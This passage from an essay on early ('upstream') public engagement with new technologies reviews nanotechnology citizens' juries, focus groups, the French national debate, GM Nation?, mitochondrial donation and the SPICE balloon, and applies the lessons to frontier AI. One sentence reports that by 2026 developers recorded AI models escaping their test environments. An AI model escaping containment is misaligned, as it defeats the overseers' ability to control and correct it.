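| Nanodialogue 3: water in Zimbabwe | July 2006 | Sciencewise and Practical Action, a charity | Representatives of two communities | Three days |
| Nanodialogue 4: consumer products | Autumn 2006 | Sciencewise and Unilever | Four focus groups | One round of discussions |
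| US National Citizens' Technology Forum | March 2008 | National Science Foundation | 74 | Two weekends and nine two-hour online sessions |
| UK dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare | 2008 | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | Groups in four cities | Two meetings per group |
| French national debate | October 2009–February 2010 | French government | Anyone who came | 17 planned meetings |

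### NanoJury UK

A citizens' jury is a small version of a citizens' assembly, in which a dozen or so people hear and question witnesses, then make recommendations. Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge, had the idea of holding one on nanotechnology. The Guardian joined as media partner, and PEALS, a research centre at Newcastle University, ran the jury in Calderdale, a district of West Yorkshire.

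The organisers wrote to people on the electoral register and asked youth and community workers to suggest others, because they wanted people whose views seldom reach policy makers. Gavelin and colleagues count 16 jurors. Singh's *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* reports that 25 people were recruited, and Wilsdon's contemporary account in openDemocracy, *Small talk*, gives 20.

The jurors spent their first eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime in their area, a subject they had chosen themselves. They spent the next ten on nanotechnology, with six witnesses chosen by a panel that represented different interests. Singh, who worked on the project, says the jurors had helped to find the witnesses in the first half, while the organisers decided whom they would hear in the second. He also complains that the scientists and policy makers took an interest only in the second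 half, although the jurors had urgent things to say in the first.

The jurors agreed unanimously on several recommendations and made 14 others with either majority or minority support. They wanted public money to go towards long-term problems in health and the environment, and the government to be more open about its spending. They asked for plain-English labels on manufactured nanoparticles and for safety tests that treated each of them as a new substance. Where private companies paid for research, the jurors thought a public jury should look at the likely products at the outset. Richard Jackson, a businessman on the jury, told Wilsdon that "even the scientists don't know where we're going with this technology". He didn't think this was necessarily bad, but he thought it called for a public debate.

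Decision makers did almost nothing in response. Jurors presented the verdict in London in September 2005, and the Department of Trade and Industry promised to reply in the short term. Singh was still waiting for that reply when he wrote his account. Gavelin and colleagues reported in 2007 that the official group responsible had not yet replied.

### The Lancaster and Demos focus groups

From 2004 to 2006, researchers at Lancaster University and Demos ran a £226,000 project to find out how people form a view of something they have never heard of. They first conducted interviews about the GM controversy and observed nanoscience laboratories, then held focus groups.

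The five groups, which met in London and Manchester, were professional men, professional women, mothers of schoolchildren, people interested in politics and people interested in technology. The researchers chose people who were already active in local or political life. At the first two-hour session, the participants discussed technology in general. The researchers then told them about nanotechnology and showed them a golf ball, an anti-wrinkle cream and a stain-resistant shirt made with it. Next, the participants read three rival descriptions of its future, one focused on steady economic benefits, one on enhanced human bodies and senses, and one on the dangers. They had a week to read, talk to friends and keep a journal before the second session.

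Macnaghten reports that opinion in the groups usually moved through the same stages. People began by knowing nothing about nanotechnology. They were surprised by how much governments and companies were spending on it, then enthusiastic about the medical possibilities, then anxious about unforeseen side effects. Most ended up doubting that anyone could govern the technology for the common good. They worried less about what scientists might do to matter than about who would direct the scientists. They expected powerful companies to set the pace, and they expected to be "left in the dark". They often brought up GM food unprompted.

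The study's design may partly explain this pattern. People who take part in local politics are more likely than others to think about power, and the researchers deliberately avoided the official vocabulary of risks and benefits. They say they were looking for issues that might cause controversy and weren't trying to find participants who represented the country.

Another British project, Small Talk, supported 20 public events, attended by more than 1,200 people, for just under £50,000. Its audiences liked nanotechnology more than the Lancaster and Demos participants did. Most of the Small Talk audience had chosen to come because the subject interested them, and some had bought tickets, whereas the Lancaster and Demos researchers paid their participants and did not tell them the topic beforehand. Many Small Talk events were also ordinary lectures with questions at the end. The difference in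 attitudes could therefore come from who attended, how long they talked or what the organisers gave them to discuss, and the results are not enough to separate these causes.

In November 2005, twelve of the focus-group participants spent a day with twelve nanoscientists at the Natural History Museum in London. Kearnes and colleagues describe an open and friendly conversation in which the two groups found much common ground. One scientist said afterwards that the participants kept returning to responsibility and the use of technology, the same things the scientist worried about outside work.

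The researchers had decided not to ask for recommendations, so the government had nothing to accept or reject. One effect was still recorded. A woman asked a scientist whether she should put sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and the scientists present could not tell her. One of them later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

### The four Nanodialogues

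Lancaster and Demos also ran the Nanodialogues, which cost £210,000. Each of the four experiments had a partner organisation that might use the results.

The partner in the first experiment was the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales, which wanted to know what the public thought about using nanoparticles to clean contaminated land. Thirteen residents of east London met for three workshops with scientists, officials and others. They concluded that nobody should use the particles for this purpose until more was known about their long-term effects. They also wanted companies to publish all their test results, good or bad, and wanted a register of organisations working with nanotechnology, though they could not agree on whether it should be compulsory. Some of them presented the recommendations to the environment ministry.

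The Agency replied that the residents' conversations closely matched those scientists were having at the time. That was a compliment, but it also raises the question of what the residents had added, since the academies had advised 18 months earlier against releasing nanoparticles into the environment. At the least, the residents had reached a sensible position on an unfamiliar subject in three meetings.

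In the second experiment, two research councils, which distribute public research money, asked how the public should take part in their decisions. The participants supported basic research but doubted that the people who governed science were accountable enough. They wanted the public involved at every level of the research process, but in different ways at each. Only four members of the public came to the final session in Swindon, and those four wrote the recommendations. The organisers had them do this mainly to sum up the discussion and did not expect the councils to act on the recommendations.

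The third took place in Zimbabwe. Practical Action, a development charity, brought policy makers together with people from two communities to discuss whether nanotechnology could help provide clean water. The participants talked about whether people could afford any new system, who would maintain it and whether local researchers would help develop it. They thought that the research agenda should be based on needs, and that scientists should consult people before developing a product.

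In the last experiment, Demos and researchers from Unilever, the consumer goods company, wrote scenarios about food, hair products, and goods such as toothpaste, and discussed them with four focus groups in London and Newcastle. The organisers had not published the findings when Gavelin and colleagues finished their report, so this experiment is the hardest of the four to judge. Unilever was also the only partner in the four experiments that could have changed a product on its own.

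### What the organisers concluded

The government helped to pay for the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, whose job was to learn from these experiments. The group followed six British projects for two years, and Gavelin and colleagues wrote its final report. The physicist Richard Jones chaired it, and its members included organisers of the main experiments. Involve, which set up the group, exists to promote public participation, so one might expect a generous verdict.

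Participants had expected officials to use their recommendations in making policy, but the report found little evidence that officials had done so. Officials were disappointed too. Several said the projects had failed to supply "robust social intelligence", by which they meant findings they could use in making policy.

Gavelin and colleagues argue that recommendations are the wrong thing to count, or at least not the only one. They interviewed eleven members of the public and eight scientists who had taken part. Ten of the eleven and seven of the eight thought it worthwhile and would do it again. Six scientists said it had made them think about the social side of their work, although three of them already did so. Five scientists had found the public more accepting of science than they expected. The samples are small, and people who agreed to an interview may have enjoyed the events more than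 those who did not. The interviews are still decent evidence that a meeting can change the people who attend, but the members of the public had taken part in order to influence policy.

According to the report, the link to policy was missing partly because of officials' habits. Few officials attended. They assumed they could read the recommendations afterwards, and they had neither the time nor the training to do more. Gavelin and colleagues wanted officials to help plan each exercise, sit in on it and then explain publicly, within a reasonable time, which proposals they accepted and why.

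Engaging the public early created a second difficulty. An organiser told the interviewers that the scientists and the public had agreed that no person or group was taking decisions about nanotechnology as a whole. Research councils, ministries, companies and individual scientists each controlled a small part, so the organiser wondered what the participants were supposed to be engaging with. An evaluator found some of the discussions "a bit flat" for the same reason. Upstream engagement is attractive because the big decisions are still open, but at that stage there may be nobody in a position to make them.

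A later report from DEEPEN, a three-year European research project, called the efforts to involve the public in nanotechnology impressive but said they needed substantial rethinking, according to CORDIS's *EU-funded study*.

### Three later exercises

American policy had a similar history. The Human Genome Project had funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, but Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne complain that this work took the technology as given and studied only its effects. A 2003 law on nanotechnology called for attention to social questions during the research. The National Science Foundation then funded the research centre that Guston directed at Arizona State University. In March 2008 the centre and its partners held the National Citizens' Technology Forum.

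The forum's 74 participants came from six places across the country. They discussed human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology together with biology, computing and brain science to improve healthy people's abilities. A National Science Foundation report had listed communication between brains among the possible benefits, and Wilsdon and Willis had then asked who decided that such things should be research priorities. Each of the six groups met in person for a weekend, talked online with the other groups and then met again to write its own report. The groups put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people, and wanted effective regulation and fair access. By the end, the participants were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the risks. The forum was mainly a research project, and no government body had promised to act on the results.

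Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had been a partner in the second Nanodialogue. By 2008 Jones was advising it on nanotechnology, and it was preparing to fund nanotechnology research for healthcare. It held a public dialogue before settling the terms on which scientists could apply. Participants considered several kinds of research the council might support, including better diagnosis, delivering drugs to particular parts of the body, and devices that would diagnose a disease and treat it automatically. They liked technologies that would help people look after their own health, but were wary of the automatic devices, which would take decisions away from patients and doctors.

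The council used these views, along with those of scientists and doctors, in writing its call for proposals. Of the exercises in the table, this is the clearest case of public views being used. The question was smaller than most of the others, but the council had money to spend, a list of options and a deadline for choosing.

The French debate was much bigger and less successful. The government asked the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body that usually holds hearings on projects such as motorways and railways, to organise a discussion of nanotechnology in 17 towns and cities. Protesters disrupted the meetings by shouting speakers down, and the commission had to abandon several events and hold others without an audience in the room. Some of the best organised protesters belonged to the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre.

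The protesters objected to the timing as well as the motive. The organisers regarded the 2009 debate as early, but it was late for people living near Minatec, a large research centre in Grenoble that had opened in 2006. The state had also been paying for nanotechnology research for years. The protesters argued that the debate could only help people get used to a decision the state had already taken, and that anyone who took part would be giving consent. Some evidence supported them. Even the main new regulation under discussion, a compulsory register of nanomaterials, was already an official goal, because parliament had written it into a law in August 2009, two months before the first meeting.

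### What participants asked about

Officials mostly wanted to know whether nanoparticles were dangerous and whether existing regulations covered them. The academies also devoted whole chapters to ethics and public dialogue, but Wilsdon and Willis point out that most of the analysis still concerned risk. The academies had predicted that the public would ask who controlled nanotechnology and who benefited from it, but they did little to answer these questions beyond proposing more research.

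Gavelin and colleagues found the same concerns in projects with very different methods and participants. People asked what the research was for, and they were happiest with medicine and clean energy. They worried that the benefits would go to manufacturers and professionals while the risks fell on the poor. They were surprised to find unlabelled nanoparticles in ordinary products, and more surprised that nobody could say who was in charge. At an event for sixth-formers in Bristol, 52% of those who answered thought that government, scientists and the public should control the research through dialogue. Another 13% would have left it to nanoscientists, and 13% wanted a public vote on funding.

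Participants and officials shared some concerns. Many of the participants' firmest proposals were about safety, such as testing, labelling and keeping nanoparticles out of the soil, and a regulator would have recognised all of them. But people judged a risk partly by whether they trusted those who would have to manage it. A toxicologist can report how a particle affects the lungs, but not whether a ministry will act promptly on a bad result, and after BSE it was reasonable to ask. Most participants did not want the public to make the decisions itself, which one said "would be a step too far".

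The Calderdale jury supports Liebert and Schmidt's point about purposes. Nobody in 2005 could tell the jurors how nanoparticles would affect human health over 30 years, but the jurors could still say what they wanted public money to achieve.

Answers about purposes tend to be broad, however. Almost everyone prefers research that cures disease, and a minister can agree without changing any policy. Gavelin and colleagues add that the recommendations mixed science policy, industrial policy and regulation, so no single department was responsible for answering them. The healthcare dialogue avoided much of this trouble by asking about purposes in a form that one organisation could use. Its participants also cared about who would be in control, but they were comparing particular kinds of research, and the council could choose which to fund.

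## What are the strongest objections to engaging early?

Researchers still recommend upstream engagement. *Insights for inclusive upstream engagement with migrant farmworkers in agriculture*, a case study from the US–Mexico border, repeats the three standard reasons for it. Some critics fear that the public would have too much influence over things it does not understand, while others fear it would have none.

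### People cannot judge what has not touched their lives

People consulted early know the technology only from other people's descriptions. According to *Open Engagement*, many scientists do not accept that people without scientific expertise should take part in decisions about science at all.

An early exercise may collect opinions about the wrong technology, because people make sense of an unfamiliar technology by comparing it with an older one. Torgersen and Schmidt (2013) describe this in *Frames and comparators*, a paper on synthetic biology, in which scientists try to build organisms out of standard genetic parts. Few members of the public had heard of it. A discussion can't begin until the people in it roughly agree what kind of thing they are discussing, so they choose a comparison and carry over the old arguments. Those who think of GM crops talk about risk, those who think of nanotechnology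 talk about economic progress, and those who think of computers expect clever gadgets. Scientists and organisers often suggest the comparison themselves through the way they describe the subject.

Many people are also not very interested. Torgersen and Schmidt report that organisers struggle to find participants, who then often discuss the subject half-heartedly. *Using qualitative research methods in biomedical innovation* (Lyall and King, 2016) describes similar trouble recruiting for a study of attitudes to transfusions of red blood cells grown from stem cells, a product that was perhaps 20 years away from patients. One organisation took more than a year to put the researchers in touch with any patients. Only one person came to a focus group they tried to hold for people who did not know each other.

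Those Lyall and King did reach showed that people can raise an important point about a product that nobody has used. Lyall and King held 15 interviews and 12 focus groups, expecting people to object to the use of embryonic stem cells. Most people accepted it. They were more concerned that companies would turn blood from a gift into a commodity, a worry that requires no knowledge of cell biology. The sample included few middle-aged men or manual workers, so we can't tell how common this worry was.

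This objection is much weaker for the AI that people already have. Someone whose employer has introduced a chatbot, or whose child does homework with one, can describe the effects from experience, and many people hold firm opinions about AI. But when they are asked about a later system that runs a laboratory or does AI research by itself, they will probably picture the chatbot on their phone. That would be Torgersen and Schmidt's problem again, with today's AI as the misleading comparison.

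### Speculation can pass for fact

Alfred Nordmann, the philosopher who doubts that scenarios can show us the future, also objects to what early debates are about. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised the discussion of whether people should use nanotechnology to overcome their physical and mental limits. He thought supporters and opponents both made the mistake of imagining an incredible future, treating it as real and only then arguing about whether they wanted it.

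It is easy to slip into discussing a possibility as though it were on its way. Somebody says that *if* scientists could connect computers to brains, rich people would be able to buy better memories. Somebody else replies that we must *then* decide now who should get them, and the "if" has disappeared. In Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones draws attention to another of Nordmann's objections, that such speculation is a distraction. Nordmann wrote that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures".

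Some early research on nanotechnology supports him. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, point out that surveys about 20 years ago asked people how they would feel about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities. The technology did not develop in that direction, so the answers were of little use. The US National Citizens' Technology Forum discussed much the same subject in 2008.

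Stilgoe and Guston reply that promoters of technology will speculate in any case. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Emerging biotechnologies*, expectations strongly affect policy even though they often turn out wrong. Grunwald, replying to Nordmann, would allow speculation as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. A sufficiently terrible outcome also deserves attention even if it is unlikely, but people can imagine endless disasters, and this argument does not help them choose which ones to discuss.

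More practically, Rahwan and colleagues suggest testing how people react to a simulated future, an approach they call science fiction science. Researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet and randomly assign participants to different versions of it, or to different rules for its use. They then measure what the participants do as well as what they say. The simulation may be a written description, a mock app, a virtual reality scene or a person pretending to be a machine. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss whose decisions the experimenters controlled while watching through cameras.

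Rahwan and colleagues' own example is the self-driving car. From 2016 they published studies on whom a car should save when it cannot avoid a crash. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy one that put its passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions worldwide. About a decade ago, other researchers had people play economic games with software agents, long before such agents were common. The players cooperated less with cooperative agents than with other humans, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

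Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in the method. Participants may behave differently from real users, the eventual technology may not resemble the simulation, and society may change in the meantime, as it did when the Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations help only with the first problem. To limit the others, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and to look for moderate effects that appear during the experiment. For AI, they recommend studying narrow uses, such as automated medical triage, and warn that civilisation-changing scenarios are hard to turn into experiments.

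The method answers Nordmann's objection best in the cases where that objection is mildest. It also depends on prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless, and it measures reactions rather than the considered judgements that deliberation is supposed to produce. The method and deliberation could work together, though. Members of a citizens' assembly who had spent an hour with a mock-up would have more to discuss than members who had read a one-page scenario.

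Some of the speculation about AI has come true faster than it did for nanotechnology. A few years ago, a model escaping from its test environment was science fiction. By the summer of 2026, developers were reporting such escapes as incidents, so an assembly can discuss them as facts. Nordmann's objection still applies to systems far more capable than any that exist. Organisers can follow Grunwald's advice by telling participants which statements describe recorded events, which extend a measured trend and which are guesses.

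### Early debate can harden opposition and bind other people

Joyce Tait, who studies innovation at the University of Edinburgh, based her objection on the history of GM crops. In *The governance of science* (2010), she wrote that there was no evidence of direct environmental damage or health risks from approved GM crops, but that many European governments still refused to allow them. She said that campaigners had been unwilling to consider other ways of using the technology, and that the media had mostly reported their claims uncritically.

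Tait feared that public engagement would spread this pattern to other research. If public opinion can influence decisions without anyone weighing the evidence on risks and benefits, the decisions will change with the latest event or media campaign. One group's values may also restrict everyone else's choices. When the debate takes place early, people who have never seen the product decide for future people who might have liked it if they had been able to try it.

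Lyall and King share the concern that upstream engagement may inevitably restrict some innovations, because people have to debate them before all the evidence is available. It can also reinforce negative views where society has not agreed whether to develop a technology.

Britain's experience with GM crops is weak evidence against early engagement, however, because there was hardly any before opposition hardened. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon describe the hope that early engagement would instead make polarisation less likely, because people would talk before sides had formed, but they add that this is only a theory. Nanotechnology fits the theory, since it had many early exercises and little public conflict outside France, but Torgersen and Schmidt say it remains speculative whether the exercises were the reason.

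Waiting has its own risks. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* argues that engagement becomes harder once a case is publicly controversial. Lyall and King conclude that organisers have to engage the public after the worst of the uncertainty has passed and before opinions become entrenched. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to opinions instead of machines, and Lyall and King do not explain how to recognise the right moment.

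Tait is right that early participants decide for people who come later, but they do so whether they approve a technology or reject it. An approved technology may become too entrenched for later citizens to remove. With frontier AI, a restriction is often easier to undo than a permission. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies waiting for a new medicine that a restriction has delayed.

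A fixed date for reviewing each decision would deal with much of this objection. Tait's own remedy was "rules for engagement" that would set standards for the quality and breadth of the evidence, and encourage participants to listen to other people's views and accommodate them where possible. She also wanted people to consider when one group may properly limit another's choices. A well-run citizens' assembly already tries to meet the first two demands, and the third is a reasonable question to put to its members.

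### Information can divide people

Organisers of early engagement often assume that people with no opinion on a subject will consider balanced information about it even-handedly. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested this in a 2009 paper, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. They studied about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Everyone received a brief definition, and some people, chosen at random, also received a short text about the technology's possible benefits and risks.

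They had also measured the participants' values. People they called hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and dislike interference with markets, while those they called egalitarian communitarians want more equality and collective responsibility and tend to be suspicious of industry. Among those who had read only the definition, about 61% of each group expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. The few sentences of balanced text moved the groups in opposite directions. Among those who had also read them, the figure was 86% for the individualists and 23% for the communitarians.

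The result weakens the hope that the public will come to like a technology by learning about it. It is also a problem for supporters of early deliberation, which starts by informing people who have few opinions. But Kahan's participants read alone for a few minutes and could not question an expert or talk to anyone who disagreed with them. The members of NanoJury UK could do both, and they agreed unanimously on several recommendations. One small jury is weak evidence against a large experiment, but it suggests that information need not divide people who have time to discuss it.

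The experiment also doesn't show that waiting would be better. People will eventually hear about a new technology from newspapers, companies and campaigners, who are unlikely to give them a balanced account. The finding is therefore more relevant to how to inform participants than to when.

Most people have already heard a good deal about AI, so a short text would probably change fewer minds than it did in 2009. But few have considered how much risk of a serious accident a developer should be allowed to take before it has to stop, and on a question like that the effect could be just as large. Organisers can test this by recording participants' values at the start and checking whether the opinions of people with different values diverge during the deliberation.

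### Innovation does not flow in one direction

Critics object that innovation doesn't flow one way from a source. Liebert and Schmidt made this complaint about Collingridge, and Lyall and King also point to research that describes innovation as complex and interactive. Organisers still compare technology to a river, however. The University of Bath's *How Upstream Engagement is changing how we work as public engagement professionals* (2026) likens early engagement to standing near the source, where one can still shape the river's course. If the critics are right, no single early moment settles a technology's direction, and an exercise held near the laboratory may miss the decisions that matter most.

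Companies and their customers make many decisions about technology. In Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*, Jones criticised Demos for neglecting the market, which he considered the main way technology affects society. He wrote that young people might say nanotechnology should help the environment and end world poverty, but then spend their money on iPods and personal care products.

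James Wilsdon of Demos accepted the criticism in a comment under the post. He said his team had spent six months trying and failing to persuade a company to join the Nanodialogues. Unilever eventually took part, but Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) wrote in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* that engagement still concentrated overwhelmingly on universities and other public bodies, even though most innovation took place in private companies.

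Andy Stirling, who later co-wrote a review of Collingridge's work with Genus, agrees that the one-way picture is wrong and uses this as an argument for engagement. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he criticises Lord Broers, a former president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, for describing a "race to advance technology", which implies that there is only one path and the only question is how fast to follow it. Stirling thinks technology develops through a long series of branching choices, and that a branch becomes entrenched once people commit to it, even if it was not the best. His examples include the QWERTY keyboard, VHS video and the light-water nuclear reactor. In farming, large companies favour seeds they can protect with patents, so methods that would let farmers select their own varieties receive less attention.

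Each branch involves a political choice, so Stirling wants the public involved throughout. He also argues that public involvement makes decisions more rigorous. He distinguishes four conditions by how confident people are about possible outcomes and their probabilities.

| Condition | What people think they know | What public engagement can add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The outcomes and their probabilities | Judgements about which harms to count, who may bear them and how much protection is enough |
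| Uncertainty | The outcomes, but no firm probabilities | Scrutiny of whether anyone needs the technology, and of the best and worst cases |
| Ambiguity | Some probabilities, but no agreement on what counts as harm or benefit | A wider range of views about what matters |
| Ignorance | Neither the outcomes nor the probabilities | Attention to alternative paths and to who is choosing between them |

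Even under risk, where calculation works best, nobody can calculate how to weigh an injury to a worker against an illness in a child. Stirling thinks experts who insist on a single probability under uncertainty are less scientific than they appear. He points out that the first warnings about damage to the ozone layer and about the family of brain diseases that includes BSE came from outside formal risk assessment. Ambiguity can persist even after the effects are known. Two people may agree about what GM crops have done to farming and still disagree about whether it was harmful.

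This is a good answer to the scientists who would leave such decisions to experts, since it shows that experts already make value judgements. It is less convincing about what public engagement achieves in practice, because Stirling gives reasons why wider discussion should catch errors but does not compare decisions made with and without it. He also prefers exercises that map out alternatives to those that end in an agreed verdict, and expects them to make political decisions clearer and quicker. However, a minister with a deadline may well prefer a verdict.

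The branching picture describes frontier AI much better than the river does. Sales of one model help pay for the next, and its users show the developer what to change. The public therefore has many opportunities to influence the technology, and the organisers of an exercise need not fear having missed the only one. But private companies control most of these opportunities. That makes Jones's point about the market more serious for AI than it was for nanotechnology, where governments paid for much of the research and could at least invite the public to discuss how they spent the money.

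### Engagement can be a way of winning acceptance

Some critics think that engagement gives the public too little power, and that the authorities hold discussions to win acceptance for choices they have already made. *Lost in translation?* (Joly and Kaufmann, 2008) raises this objection to upstream engagement with nanotechnology, and protesters raised it at the French national debate.

Critics object that institutions can use public engagement to gain trust for a predetermined approach, and scientific bodies have given them plenty of evidence. Torgersen and Schmidt quote a report on synthetic biology from an advisory council of Europe's science academies. The report urged the academies to encourage public debate and, in the same passage, gave them a particular responsibility for preventing regulations that would stifle research. Marris (2015), in *The construction of imaginaries of the public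 as a threat*, argued that scientific institutions and government bodies saw public attitudes as an obstacle to synthetic biology, and promoted public engagement because they were afraid the public would fear the technology. Stilgoe and colleagues, who are committed supporters of engagement, acknowledge that institutions can misuse it in this way and that people like themselves could be accused of promising too much.

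Britain's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council tried to guard against this by asking, before it consulted anyone about genome editing in plants, what the consultation would be for (Smith, Hartley and colleagues, *Knowing when to talk?*, 2021). Genome editing is a group of techniques for changing an organism's DNA. The council had publicly called for "active engagement of a wide range of stakeholders" on the subject, and in 2015 and 2016 its staff worked with social scientists to decide what form this should take.

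Council staff started with a short decision tree about the reasons for engagement, designed to stop the council from going ahead merely to build trust. They could continue only if they believed outside knowledge could improve a decision the council had yet to make. They thought it could, because the council was still considering whether to adopt a funding strategy for genome editing.

The team then investigated further:

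- It read the summaries of the nine relevant research grants. Seven of them dealt only with food security and sustainable farming, and these presented a plant with new traits as the answer. The scientists explained their research in detail but were mostly vague about how it would solve problems in society.
- It looked for people with relevant knowledge and found 158, compared with 44 before. The council had previously relied mainly on academics and policy specialists.
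- It interviewed 14 members of staff about how the results of an engagement exercise could reach a decision.

The interviews changed the plan. The council was not going to set new priorities for the whole organisation, and genome editing did not qualify for its special funding, which was reserved for neglected or scattered fields. Staff also disliked picking a winning technology. They could have changed who sat on the council's advisory panels, but that was a large reform and needed approval from the top. They could also have revised the council's published position on genome editing, but that alone would not have affected funding.

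An exercise would therefore have had no decision to inform. The team recommended that the council hold no exercise unless it was connected to a decision, and that it look for ways to bring wider knowledge into its panels and priorities. When Smith and colleagues published their account in 2021, the council had still not held a public exercise on genome editing.

Two of the four authors came from the research council side, so the paper is partly the council's favourable account of its own judgement. They do admit that the outcome is uncomfortable, because it left the subject to experts. An unwilling organisation could also abuse the test by arranging its affairs so that no decision is ever open, which would always give it a principled reason not to consult anyone. Still, unlike the organisers of some nanotechnology exercises, the council avoided asking people to give up their time for nothing.

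The objection applies fully to frontier AI, even though the public is familiar with chatbots. AI companies have strong reasons to seek acceptance because they need customers, investors and permission to build data centres. Before inviting anyone, a company that applied the council's test honestly would have to name a decision it had not yet made and was willing to change.

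## Has early engagement changed decisions more than late engagement?

Supporters of upstream engagement expect the public to have more influence when organisers consult it early. A proper test would need many similar exercises, randomly assigned to be held early or late, and governments do not run public debates that way. The evidence is a handful of cases with fairly good records of what decision makers did in response. In most of them, the people who wrote the record had also run, funded or taken part in the exercise.

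"Early" can also mean before anyone uses the technology, before people have taken sides, or before officials make a particular decision, and these moments can be years apart.

### GM crops in 1994 and 2003

Britain asked ordinary people about GM crops twice. The 1994 conference came before the controversy but had no link to policy. The GM Nation? debate in 2003 came late for public opinion, as shops had already stopped selling GM tomato paste and campaigners had attacked trial fields. But it was in time for the decision on commercial growing. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, no GM crop yet had all the approvals it needed to be grown commercially in Britain.

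Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official but unpaid evaluators, describe it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). It lasted six weeks. The organisers estimated that about 20,000 people went to open meetings, and 36,553 questionnaires came back. Because anyone could attend the meetings, the organisers also recruited 77 ordinary people into ten small groups, which met twice, two weeks apart. Hansard (2003) records that ministers promised to weigh the results alongside a science review, an economic study and farm trials of the crops.

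The debate found general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon. People who already followed the subject were the most hostile. The others were more open-minded but still cautious, and seemed to become more hostile as they learned more.

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape in the trials but accept one GM maize, with conditions. She based this on the trials' measurements of effects on farmland wildlife. An opposition MP asked what the point of the debate had been. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed it had never meant it as a referendum. She added that the public wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and that her rules provided them. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence and could see no clear input from it in the policy that followed.

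Three weeks later Bayer, the only company authorised to grow the maize, abandoned the crop. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that the company blamed government constraints for making it unprofitable. Most participants in the debate would have welcomed the result, but that is poor evidence that they caused it. Beckett had justified her conditions by citing the trials and the coming ban on a weedkiller used on ordinary maize. The debate may have made her more willing to be strict, but the record doesn't show that it did.

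The debate's broad subject probably reduced its influence. Participants discussed GM farming in general, while officials still had to judge each crop separately. A minister could not easily turn general unease into a reason for refusing one kind of maize. The organisers were also vague about what they wanted. They listed their objectives in writing only after the evaluators pressed them, and the evaluators received the list after the first preparatory workshop.

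### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA. Faults in this DNA can cause serious disease, and a mother can pass them on to her children. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the main DNA from her egg or embryo into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people. British law allowed research on this but not treatment, so Parliament had to approve new regulations before any clinic could offer it.

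Ministers asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to consult the public before they considered changing the law. In *Government to seek public views on changing the law to find cures*, the science minister, David Willetts, called the discovery potentially life-saving but said the government had to hear the public's views first.

Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, describe five parts to the consultation, which took place in 2012:

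- workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, each with about 30 people, who met more than once;
- a representative survey of 979 people;
- two open meetings, with 92 people in total;
- discussions with seven people affected by mitochondrial disease;
- an open questionnaire, which 1,836 people and organisations answered.

The HFEA told the government that it had found "broad public support", according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*. In June 2013 the Department of Health announced that it would draft regulations. The House of Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015 (Vogel and Stokstad, 2015, *U.K. Parliament Approves Controversial Three-Parent Mitochondrial Gene Therapy*), and Parliament gave its final approval the same month.

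This exercise looks like a clear success. Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, calls the public's views crucial to the change in the law, but she worked for Sciencewise, which had helped pay for the exercise. Watermeyer and Rowe are more cautious, and could only infer that the evidence had helped the government make a better-informed decision. Some of the Cardiff participants doubted that their views would make any difference.

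Most of the public agreed with a change that a minister had already praised, so nobody knows what the government would have done if they had opposed it. Respondents to the open questionnaire did narrowly oppose it. Watermeyer and Rowe would give their answers less weight because they filled in the questionnaire alone, whereas the workshop participants could ask questions and argue. But the people in the representative survey had not deliberated either, and Humphris-Bach reports that more than half of them were positive. The questionnaire result more likely came out negative because anyone could respond and opponents were keener to do so. GM Nation? had attracted unusually critical participants in the same way.

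The public engagement came at a middle stage. Scientists had already developed the techniques, so the public had no say in whether to develop them, but no British clinic could use them yet.

### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers planned a small outdoor test in late September 2011, in which a balloon would lift a pipe one kilometre. They wanted to see how the balloon and pipe moved and how well computer models predicted the movement, according to *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment*.

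The research councils funding the project required the test to pass a "stage gate", a checkpoint that a project must clear before it can continue. An independent panel assessed the team's response to a set of criteria on responsible innovation (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). The result in June 2011 was "pass pending" (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016, *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*). The funders then postponed the test so the team could find out what other people thought of it.

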